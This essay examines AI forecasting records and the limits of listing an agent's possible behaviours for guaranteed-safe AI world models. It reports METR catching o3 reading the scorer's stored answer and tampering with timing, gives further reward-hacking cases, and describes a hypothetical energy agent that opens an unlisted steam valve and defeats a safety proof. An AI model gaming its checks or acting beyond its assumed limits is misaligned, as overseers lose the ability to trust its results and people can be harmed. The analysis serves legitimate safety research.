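| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
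| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests and badly on revenue. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They were also unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, since half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

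Other groups have been further off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that now have answers. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it happened, and AI experts had given it 8.6 per cent.

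Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the mistakes about AI don't reflect a general tendency to underestimate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, which fits what Farmer and Lafond found about costs.

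The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts has also underestimated AI progress. At the end of 2025, its median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. This makes the jump less dramatic, but the forecast was still far too low.

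In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

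Forecasts that extend a trend can fail when the trend changes. In January 2026 a METR employee forecast that the 50 per cent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, and the forecaster had added a little in case progress was speeding up. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the forecaster raised the estimate to over 100 hours. The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. This made the rate of progress hard to measure and even harder to predict.

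Nobody can score the longest forecasts yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years. It leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. In spring 2026, the Institute's panel, using a demanding definition, gave a median date of 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century.

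Even the successful forecasts were about results rather than methods. The same is true of a forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), where the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040.

### Choosing a result and thinking of one

Long-range forecasts of particular inventions have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel score the list in 2002. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications, where forecasters could rely on steady trends. Most items on such lists describe what an invention will do rather than how it will work.

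*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and language models could tell real summaries of recent *Journal of Neuroscience* studies from versions altered to give a different result. The 171 people with expertise in neuroscience were right 63.4 per cent of the time, and those who rated themselves most expert on the topic reached 66.2 per cent. Language models averaged 81.4 per cent. The researchers counted a model as choosing the version whose text was more predictable to the model.

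The models had probably not memorised the answers, since Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. The models also did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the rest of the summary. But scientists usually write a summary after they know the result, and the way they introduce the question may hint at the answer. Somebody forecasting the result before the experiment would have only the plan.

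It is also unclear what the models had learned. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text printed backwards also did very well on this test. A model can apparently pick out the true result by learning patterns in scientific writing, without reading it at all like a neuroscientist. This doesn't make its choices less accurate, but it makes it harder to predict when they will become unreliable.

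Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested the same kind of choice in AI research. The forecaster is given two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and picks the one that did better in tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it read related papers published before June 2024. It chose correctly in 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after that date.

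Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That slightly understates the model's performance, because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and counted the answer as right only if both choices were right. Random guessing would have scored only 25 per cent.

They also compared the trained system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority choice was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), against 29 (64.4 per cent) for the system. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs (60 per cent). The comparison shows that the task is hard for people, but with so few pairs it is weak evidence of how far ahead the system is.

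A smaller model can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.1 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. But the training ideas and the main test ideas were from the same years, so the model could learn from research that came after some of the ideas it was judging, which no real forecaster can do.

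Forecasters of world events also usually get the options from someone else. In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. Wilson (2026) also reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI forecaster.

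In all these tests, somebody else has already thought of the answer. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could not predict the wheel, but if a stranger had shown him drawings of a wheel and a sledge and asked which would carry a load further, he might well have chosen correctly, because he would not have had to invent the wheel himself.

Choosing well is still valuable when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose that a laboratory has 1,024 ideas and runs a knockout tournament, in which a model compares two ideas at a time. If the best idea has a 77 per cent chance of winning each of its ten comparisons, independently of the others, it wins the tournament with probability

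0.77¹⁰ ≈ 7%

A random draw would pick it about 0.1 per cent of the time. The model makes success about 75 times more likely, but it fails in 93 tournaments out of 100 and can choose only from the ideas entered. If another program supplies the ideas, the two together might make a discovery. Wen and colleagues' system was right 63.6 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas, some of which an AI system had generated. But the laboratory then can't know what the ideas are until the program has produced them.

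### Strategies that builders had not considered

The best-known surprise from an AI system came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many commentators, and the program estimated that a human would play it about once in ten thousand times. AlphaGo won the game. The move was a surprise even though everyone could list the legal moves.

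Other early systems found moves that their builders didn't know were possible. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with a ramp. Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers hadn't known their simulation allowed.

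Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many similar stories from people who use programs that imitate evolution. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures that could move fast, but got tall ones that fell over. In another, programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One learned to place moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory representing the board and crashed.

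Today's language models do this kind of thing in ordinary programming work. In 2025 METR, which is independent of OpenAI, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster version of a calculation. The model wrote a program that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that answer. It also interfered with how the software measured time. METR found this by examining what the model had done.

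Mule and colleagues had a milder problem in 2026 when they first tried to train their model by rewarding correct predictions. It repeatedly found ways to earn the reward without giving the complete reasoning they wanted, so they changed the training. This is their own account, and nobody else seems to have checked it. Researchers have known for years that models exploit badly designed rewards, so they could have expected a problem like this without knowing what form it would take.

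Mathematics has the clearest examples of useful surprises, because other people can check them:

- In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best known method of that kind had needed 49 since 1969. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra, and other mathematicians soon confirmed it and found a version that doesn't need complex numbers.
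- In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The competition's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI arranged for former medallists to mark its own, so that result had less independent support.
- In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They wrote it in Lean, so a computer can check every step. The computer can't check that the formal statement is the question Erdős meant, and people had to judge that because his wording was unclear.

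In each case, Vingean uncertainty was harmless because the builders knew what they were looking for and other people could check the result. The program that searched for the stored answer also did what it was rewarded for, but the reward did not quite match what METR wanted.

### What collections of surprises leave out

It is hard to tell from such stories how often AI systems surprise their builders. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising cases, so a researcher whose creatures learned to walk as planned had nothing to send in. Ten strange results could come from twenty experiments, which would make surprise normal, or from a million, which would make it very rare.

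One remedy is to count the unsurprising cases too. METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 per cent) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (less than 1 per cent) at a broader set. In the first set, the model could usually see how METR would score its work. Nobody could have worked out these rates, or how much they depended on the task, from the most striking examples alone.

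Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. That is a remarkable result, but a reader who heard only about its 48-multiplication algorithm for matrices might think it usually improves on the best known solution.

Collections can also make surprises look too rare. They include only strategies that somebody noticed, and a program that cheats well may just look like one that scored well. Companies may also keep embarrassing cases to themselves. Whether a strategy counts as a surprise depends on whose expectations it upset. A computer security expert might have thought at once of searching the memory for the answer, even if the people who wrote the test had not.

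For some purposes, the frequency doesn't matter. If the hide-and-seek simulation's designers had claimed to have listed everything their agents could do, a single seeker riding on a box would have proved them wrong.

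## Whether future possibilities can be listed in advance

The designers of the hide-and-seek simulation could have discovered box-riding by studying their code, since the simulation's rules and set of objects were fixed. Stuart Kauffman, the biologist known for the idea of the "adjacent possible", thinks no amount of study would reveal every possibility in the living world, because organisms keep finding new uses for what already exists. If he is right and the same is true of inventive agents, nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might bring about.

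### The uses of a screwdriver

*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (Kauffman, 2013) starts with a game of billiards. The balls and the edges of the table determine which positions and speeds are possible, so a physicist can write down the whole state space before anybody takes a shot, and then use Newton's laws to calculate how the balls will move.

Kauffman argues that biologists can't do this for evolution. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, give the argument at length. It has six steps:

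1. To deduce how a system will develop, we first have to specify its state space.
2. In evolution, the state space has to include functions, meaning what the parts of an organism do to keep it alive. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, not to make a thumping sound.
3. Parts of organisms acquire new functions.
4. The possible uses of a part are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no procedure can list them all.
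5. Therefore nobody can specify the state space of evolution in advance.
6. Therefore there is no law from which anybody could deduce the course of evolution.

Longo and colleagues' main example of a new function is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. They say it evolved from the lungs of certain fish after water got into them, leaving a sac of water and air. A worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in a swim bladder only after swim bladders existed. They argue that nobody could name every part of the human body that might acquire a new function in the next three million years, because nobody could list all the environments our descendants might live in, or know when the list was complete.

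The screwdriver illustrates the fourth step. *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) lists uses for one that include turning a screw, opening a tin of paint, wedging a door shut, tying it to a stick to spear fish, and renting out the spear for 5 per cent of the catch. Nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection, and we don't know what people will use one for in a thousand years. We can't deduce the other uses from the ones we know. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) compares such new uses to jury-rigging, or making do with whatever is at hand, and claims that there is no deductive theory of jury-rigging.

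Kauffman extends the argument to economies, legal systems and cultures. The argument seems to apply even more strongly to inventive agents, because a burglar can simply think of a new use for a screwdriver, while a bacterium needs a mutation to give one of its molecules a new use.

The fourth step is the weakest. A list needs some order, but the order doesn't have to be a natural one. We could program a computer to print every string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest, and every use that anyone can describe in writing would eventually appear. Kauffman and Roli object that the names for new uses don't exist yet, but we can spell those names with letters we already have. A monk in 1265 had every letter he needed to write "short an electrical connection", although he couldn't have known what it meant.

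The printout would be useless. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, strings of a hundred characters. Almost all of them are nonsense, and the computer has no way to mark the few that describe something a screwdriver can do. The difficulty is picking out those uses. Kauffman gives good reasons to doubt that anyone has a procedure for this, but he doesn't prove that none exists, because "indefinite" is not a mathematical property from which that would follow. Bugbee, in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, concluded that Kauffman's arguments in an earlier book, *Investigations*, do not succeed either.

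Kauffman and Roli also claim that we can't apply set theory to new uses of objects. Two sets are identical if they have exactly the same members, and they argue that we can't prove that the uses of a screwdriver are or aren't the same as those of an engine block. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because a set can have definite members without anyone knowing what they are. For example, mathematicians treat the counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture as a set, although nobody knows whether there are any.

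### Every configuration, but not the ones that matter

A physicist might reply that the state space is already complete if we describe the world finely enough. If the householder's model records the position of every atom on her doorstep, its state space includes the locksmith with a copied key in his pocket and every other arrangement he could bring about, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

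In response to this objection, Kauffman and Roli argue that in biology we have to explain the parts by the whole, so the description has to start with organisms and what they need. A heart exists because animals with hearts survived, and a list of atomic positions doesn't identify anything as a heart. Once we have seen a heart, we can explain it in physical terms, but explaining it is different from foreseeing it.

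A complete list of possibilities can be uninformative, as proteins show. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. That description covers all of them, but a chemist can't tell from it which would carry oxygen or be poisonous. She can't make them all to find out, either. Kauffman and Roli calculate that if all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe made proteins at the fastest rate physics allows, it would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe to make every one. From their own figures, the answer should be about 10¹²⁰ times, which strengthens their point.

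Montévil's *Possibility spaces and the notion of novelty* gives the most careful version of this reply, beginning with a paradox about music. The philosopher Henri Bergson held that nobody can have a precise idea of a symphony before someone composes it, because having that idea is composing it, much as MacIntyre's forecaster invented the wheel by describing it. But a score is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite set, so we can already define the set of all possible scores, which includes every future symphony.

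Montévil resolves the paradox by distinguishing generic properties, which we can state for all members of a set at once, from specific properties, which belong to individual members. Physicists often need only generic properties. The law for a falling body is the same whatever its mass, so they don't have to examine each mass. But the properties that make a score a good symphony are specific to that score, and they also depend on the listeners. Montévil suspects that Erik Satie's music would not have made much sense to Bach. Defining the set of scores is therefore enough for designing music-printing software, but not for predicting what audiences will want to hear.

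He applies the same distinction to DNA. Even if an organism's DNA completely determined its body, the set of all sequences of the four DNA letters would not show which sequences produce a living animal, let alone one that can fly. He calls the members of such a set "pre-possibilities".

What matters to people can also change while the physical possibilities stay the same. A slip of paper with sixteen random letters would have meant nothing to a householder in 1900, but today it may be the password to a bank account. An atom-by-atom model made in 1900 would have included the slip, but nobody then would have written a safety specification forbidding the locksmith to read it.

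So a complete state space can exist, as the physicist says, but Montévil is right that having one doesn't tell us which of its members to worry about. Kauffman goes further and holds that life creates possibilities that did not exist before. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, objects that this theory makes unstated assumptions about what possibilities are and in what sense they exist before they become actual. A forecaster doesn't have to settle this, because if she can't recognise a dangerous possibility in advance, it makes no difference to her whether it already existed.

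Someone who can't list the possibilities in advance may still be able to predict some results. Longo and colleagues note that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar camera-like eyes, probably because both faced similar physical constraints. A biologist who couldn't list what animals might evolve could still have guessed that hunters in well-lit water would often evolve good eyesight.

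### Plans that an observer could not recognise

Even when every possibility can be listed, an observer may not be able to use the list. The rules of chess let a beginner generate every legal move, but if players have twenty legal moves at each turn, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways to play the next ten moves. A strong program is therefore cognitively uncontainable for the beginner, in Arbital's sense. He can't hold all its strategies in mind, so he can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do.

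In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know, so the observer would not recognise that a plan would work, even after seeing it. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. If we proposed bringing in cold water from the river, she would probably see the point. If we showed her a drawing of an air conditioner, without explaining it or switching one on, she would have no reason to think it would cool anything. She would first have to learn facts such as that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands.

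This makes it hard to keep an agent safe by reviewing its plans. A reviewer who approves only the plans she understands would reject the air conditioner. She could instead test it for an afternoon, which would convince her that it cools the house. But a test of whether a plan works may not reveal what else it does. When engineers began using chlorofluorocarbons as coolants around 1930, they understood very well why these gases cooled things. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

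Cognitive uncontainability differs from Vinge's principle, which concerns the exact actions of a more capable agent. Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors against someone very good at reading people. You can't predict her next throw, as Vinge's principle implies, but you can easily hold all three possibilities in mind.

Even a less capable agent can be uncontainable if it searches where we wouldn't, like the program that produced a makeshift radio. An engineer who saw only the circuit diagram could not have worked out why the circuit produced a signal, because the signal came from nearby computers that the diagram didn't show. The program had no information about the computers either. It kept whatever worked. Arbital's definition of the strong form of uncontainability seems slightly too narrow, because it requires the agent to know something we don't.

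### Conditions that nobody mentions

Listing what an agent might do is not enough to predict the results, because each action succeeds only under certain conditions. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the difficulty of listing all these conditions the qualification problem. He illustrated it with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Anyone who solves the puzzle assumes that the boat doesn't leak and that nobody has stolen the oars. We could add these conditions to the puzzle, but a determined reader could always think of another.

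McCarthy's remedy was to have a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. The program concludes that the boat will float, and withdraws that conclusion if a leak is added to its facts. People reason like this all the time, and it works well because most boats don't leak. It works much less well against an inventive agent, which may be looking for the exceptions that everybody else ignores. For example, a bank may assume its vault is secure because it knows of no weakness, but a burglar may find one the bank has missed.

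Kauffman connects the screwdriver with the frame problem of computer science. Most researchers use that term for a related difficulty, that of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged. When the locksmith drills the lock, the colour of the door and the price of bread stay the same, but a program can infer this only if its rules imply it.

People who need a list in practice have to stop somewhere. *CreativityBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find new uses for objects, is based on lists of what each part of an object can do. The instructions for generating these lists require exactly six uses of each part and exclude uses that are too rare to be practically meaningful. They also require a full account of when each use would fail, such as when the user lacks the skill or the material is too hard, but this account ends with the catch-all "other practical limitations". These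 limits are reasonable for a test, but someone responsible for safety may need to know about a rare use or an unusual failure.

### Why an ordinary state space leaves no room for unawareness

It is hard to represent within a model the fact that its list of possibilities may be incomplete. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) shows why. In one of its examples, which happened to the economist Oliver Hart, a man plans a new house and it never occurs to him that city regulations might rule out his driveway.

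In a standard model, a fact corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. Let E be the fact that the regulations rule out the driveway, and consider four assumptions:

1. If Hart is unaware of something, he doesn't know it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
2. Hart never knows that he is unaware of E in particular, since knowing this would make him aware of it.
3. If Hart is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of E.
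4. Hart knows everything that is true in all the states of the model.

Each assumption seems plausible, but together they imply that Hart is never unaware of anything. Suppose that in some state he is unaware of E, and call this fact U. The third assumption implies that he is unaware of U, and the first then implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know U. But the second implies that he doesn't know U in any state, so "Hart doesn't know U" is true in every state. The fourth then implies that he knows that he doesn't know U, which is a contradiction.

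The problem arises because the model treats each fact as the set of states in which it is true. "Either it will rain or it won't" and "either the regulations rule out the driveway or they don't" are both true in every state, so the model treats them as the same fact. In the model, anyone who knows the first therefore knows the second, and to know the second they must have thought of the regulations.

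Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, replies that somebody who is unaware of something doesn't know everything that is true in all states. Dekel and colleagues therefore can't use the fourth assumption to refute the standard model, and Rathke proposes a revised version that leaves room for unawareness. This reply seems fair, but it still requires changing the usual account of knowledge.

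*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead uses several state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. The householder's space has her four states of door and lock. The locksmith's space also records whether he has a copy of the key, so it has eight states, two for each of hers. She reasons correctly about her four states but never considers whether he has a copy.

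This is a useful way to describe somebody else's unawareness. But an economist has to know about the copied key to write down the model, so she can't use the model to describe what she has never thought of. Similarly, the builders of a world model can represent an operator who knows less than they do, but not the things that none of them know.

### Changing one's beliefs after a discovery

Sooner or later an unaware person may discover what she was missing. Bayes's rule doesn't tell her what to do next, since it revises only probabilities she already has. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When somebody adds a new possibility, she should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones:

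P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Suppose the conservationist thought the moth had a 60 per cent chance of eating the prickly pear and a 40 per cent chance of leaving every plant alone. A colleague then points out that it might eat native plants instead. If the conservationist decides that this is 20 per cent likely, she has 80 per cent left to divide between the old possibilities. To keep them in the ratio of three to two, she gives them 48 and 32 per cent.

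The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give the new possibility. It also assumes that the discovery gives her no evidence about the relative probabilities of the old ones. If her colleague thought of native plants because a related moth had ignored cactus in another country, this moth probably finds cactus less attractive too, so she should lower the 48 per cent further than the 32. The rule is therefore a sensible starting point only when someone has thought of a new possibility without also learning something about the world.

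### What a catch-all can do

We can put a single catch-all entry in the model from the start to cover everything not on the list, instead of waiting for discoveries. Dekel and colleagues grant that a person may plausibly know that she is unaware of something, though she can't know what it is.

A catch-all stops the listed possibilities from adding up to 100 per cent, which would make their combined probability too high. A forecaster can also shift probability to the catch-all if the evidence doesn't fit anything on her list, but she may not be able to calculate how much to shift.

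Suppose the vaccines in the clinic's fridge have become warm overnight. The engineer's list has two explanations, that the agent switched off the fridge and that the motor failed. She gives these 95 per cent between them and keeps 5 per cent for "something else". She then finds a record showing that the motor ran all night. If either listed explanation were true, there would be only one chance in a thousand of such a record, because the recorder would have to be faulty. To update the catch-all, she has to decide how likely the record would be if something else had happened. If she says 50 per cent, the new probability of the catch-all is

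(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 96%

If she says 1 per cent, it is only about 34 per cent. She is right to become more suspicious, but she has no way to work out the right figure, because "something else" includes anything from blocked ventilation to a practical joke.

The catch-all also does little to help her decide what to do. She can't estimate how bad "something else" would be, prove that the agent will avoid it, or prepare for it except in general ways, such as keeping spare vaccines elsewhere. A model can allow for unlisted behaviour by over-approximation, but its builders then have to say what that behaviour might do to the things they care about.

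Physicists can include an entry for unknown possibilities in some calculations. Longo and colleagues describe how, in quantum mechanics, a physicist who knows only part of a system's state space adds a "leakage term" for the chance that the system ends up in the unknown part. She can calculate with this term because it affects the known part in a definite way. Physicists also have models in which the number of particles varies, but they know what kinds of particles could appear. The engineer has no comparable information about "something else".

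### Estimating the chance of something new

We can sometimes estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type, even though nobody can calculate the probability of a particular unknown event. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the standard method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a security team has recorded 200 attempts to break into a firm's computers and sorted them by method. Thirty of the attempts used a method that appears only once in the records. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will use a new method is

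30 / 200 = 15%

This works because any recorded attempt can be treated as if it came after the other 199. Its method would then have been new if none of the others used it, which is true of thirty of the 200 attempts. If the next attempt is like the recorded ones, it should have about a 30 in 200 chance of using a new method.

The team can estimate the total probability of the undiscovered methods without knowing how many there are or what they look like. This is a counterexample to Kauffman and Roli's argument that we can't define probabilities, and so can't estimate our error, when we don't know all the possible outcomes. Their argument does hold for the probability of each unknown outcome.

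However, the estimate assumes that the next attempt comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. This would be reasonable if the attempts came from a fixed program that chose its methods at random. People meet new songs and words at steady rates, which suggests that such estimates can also be useful for human habits, provided the forecaster allows for a gradual decline in the rate.

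The assumption fails when the source learns. Suppose the intruder studies a new kind of software, and half of his later attempts use methods that he has just learned and the team has never seen. The other half are like the old ones, so 15 per cent of them are new to the team. The chance that the next attempt is new is then

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 15% = 57.5%

though the records still give 15 per cent. The team may even cause the change itself. If it blocks every method it has recorded, an intruder who notices has no reason to use them again, and nearly all his later attempts will be new. Learning can also have the opposite effect. An intruder who finds one method that always works may stop trying others, and the true figure will fall towards zero.

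The team could use only the most recent records, so that the estimate reflects his new skills sooner. But if he makes ten attempts a month and learns something every week, the team will never have enough recent records for an accurate estimate. He can also mislead the team on purpose by using well-known methods for a year and saving a new one for the day when it matters most. The estimate will then be at its lowest just before he uses the new method.

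## What a world model can guarantee without a complete list

A security team that can't list an intruder's methods can still block every remote attack on a computer by disconnecting it from all networks. This works even against attacks nobody has invented yet, because they all need a connection. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees like this for powerful AI systems. In their proposal, a verifier uses a world model to prove that a system meets a safety specification whatever it does. To do this without listing everything an inventive agent might do, engineers have to find a fact that limits all of its strategies at once.

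Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers now understand the theory much better, and fewer than 0.4 per cent of bridges fail per decade.

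### One limit on every strategy

Suppose the firm's AI agent also controls the building's hot-water tank. The tank holds 500 kg of water at 20°C, and the agent can switch a 10 kW electric heater on or off at any time. The specification requires the water to stay below 80°C for the next three hours, because hotter water would damage the pipes.

If the agent makes one decision every second, it has 2¹⁰⁸⁰⁰, or about 10³²⁵¹, possible strategies. The engineer can't check them one by one, but she doesn't have to. Whatever the agent does, the heater can't supply more than 10 kW for three hours, which comes to 108 million joules. It takes about 2.09 million joules to warm 500 kg of water by one degree, so the final temperature T satisfies

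T ≤ 20 + 108 / 2.09 ≈ 72°C

The engineer doesn't know when the heater will be on, and the water could end up at 25 degrees or at 70, but she has proved that it will stay below 80. Like proofs about a successor's unknown actions, her proof relies on something that all the possible actions have in common.

Her model is an over-approximation, since it deliberately allows more than can happen. Let R be the set of situations that can really arise, M the set that the model allows, and B the set that the specification forbids. If

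R ⊆ M and M ∩ B = ∅

then no situation in R is in B, so nothing forbidden can happen. M can include many situations that never occur. The engineer ignored the heat that escapes through the walls of the tank, for example, so her model allows temperatures that the real water won't reach. This error is harmless because it only makes the tank look more dangerous than it is.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of the proposal, explains this by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature. For the same reason, the engineer doesn't need perfect measurements of the tank at the start, and her bound still holds if she knows only that the water is no warmer than 20°C.

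### Shielding conditions

The bound holds only if nothing except the heater warms the water. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that regularities in nature generally depend on this kind of shielding from outside disturbances. Engineers constantly rely on it, usually without saying so, because most disturbances are rare.

Now suppose the agent discovers a valve that connects the tank to a pipe of waste steam from the clinic's sterilisers. The steam can supply 5 kW for nothing. The agent has instructions to cut the energy bill, and electricity is cheap for the next three hours, so it opens the valve and leaves the heater on as well. The two sources together can supply 162 million joules, and the bound becomes

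T ≤ 20 + 162 / 2.09 ≈ 97°C

If the tank is well insulated, the water will get close to that temperature and damage the pipes. The engineer's arithmetic was correct, and her proof covered every way of using the heater. But it assumed that the heater was the only source of heat, and the agent made that assumption false. In the notation above, R is no longer a subset of M. The agent didn't need to intend harm, since a good energy manager would look for free heat.

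The bound depends on other conditions too. If the agent drained half the tank, the heater alone could boil the rest in under two and a half hours. If the pump that mixes the water stopped, the top of the tank could get much hotter than the average. If a supplier had fitted a 12 kW heater by mistake, the bound would rise to 82°C. The engineer can add any of these conditions once she has thought of it, but, as with McCarthy's boat, she can't be sure her list is complete.

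Sometimes engineers can build the shielding instead of assuming it. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of steam locomotives, which are complex machines but very rarely leave their rails, so the people responsible for their safety don't have to consider what one would do in a field or on a beach. Worden wants AI systems to have similar guardrails, which would prevent harm whatever the neural network inside does. But an inventive agent, unlike a locomotive, may search for ways around whatever confines it.

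Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that, for models based on the laws of physics, the specification can require the system to stay within the range of conditions where those laws are known to be accurate. Similarly, the engineer could add "the steam valve stays shut" to her specification. The verifier would then have to prove that the agent can't open the valve, rather than leave this as a hidden assumption. But she can add this requirement only for valves she knows about.

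A guarantee that held in every possible world would need no shielding. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in all possible worlds. Level 3 consists of models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 of models proved to follow from physical law. But a guarantee that assumes less about the world can cover less of what people want to protect. An engineer might reach level 5 for the claim that a program never issues the command "heater on" twice in a row, since that depends only on the program. She couldn't reach it for a claim about how hot the water gets, because some possible worlds contain steam pipes that could also heat the water.

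### How much of the world can engineers bound?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that guarantees of this kind will only ever apply to simplified models, not to the world itself. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed. They had no guarantee that the lander would reach the ground safely, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program.

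Dickson is right that a proof about software isn't a proof about a landing. But the bound on the tank is about the physical world, because conservation of energy limits how hot real water can get. The bound holds only under certain conditions, some of which the engineer can check by walking round the tank. It was easy to find because safety depended on a single quantity limited by a law of physics, which is true of few of the harms people fear from AI.

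Dickson also says the proposal's advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that they need only guarantee a measurable limit on the risk. This correction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Dickson, because a proof that the risk is at most 1 per cent depends on its model just as much as a proof that the risk is zero.

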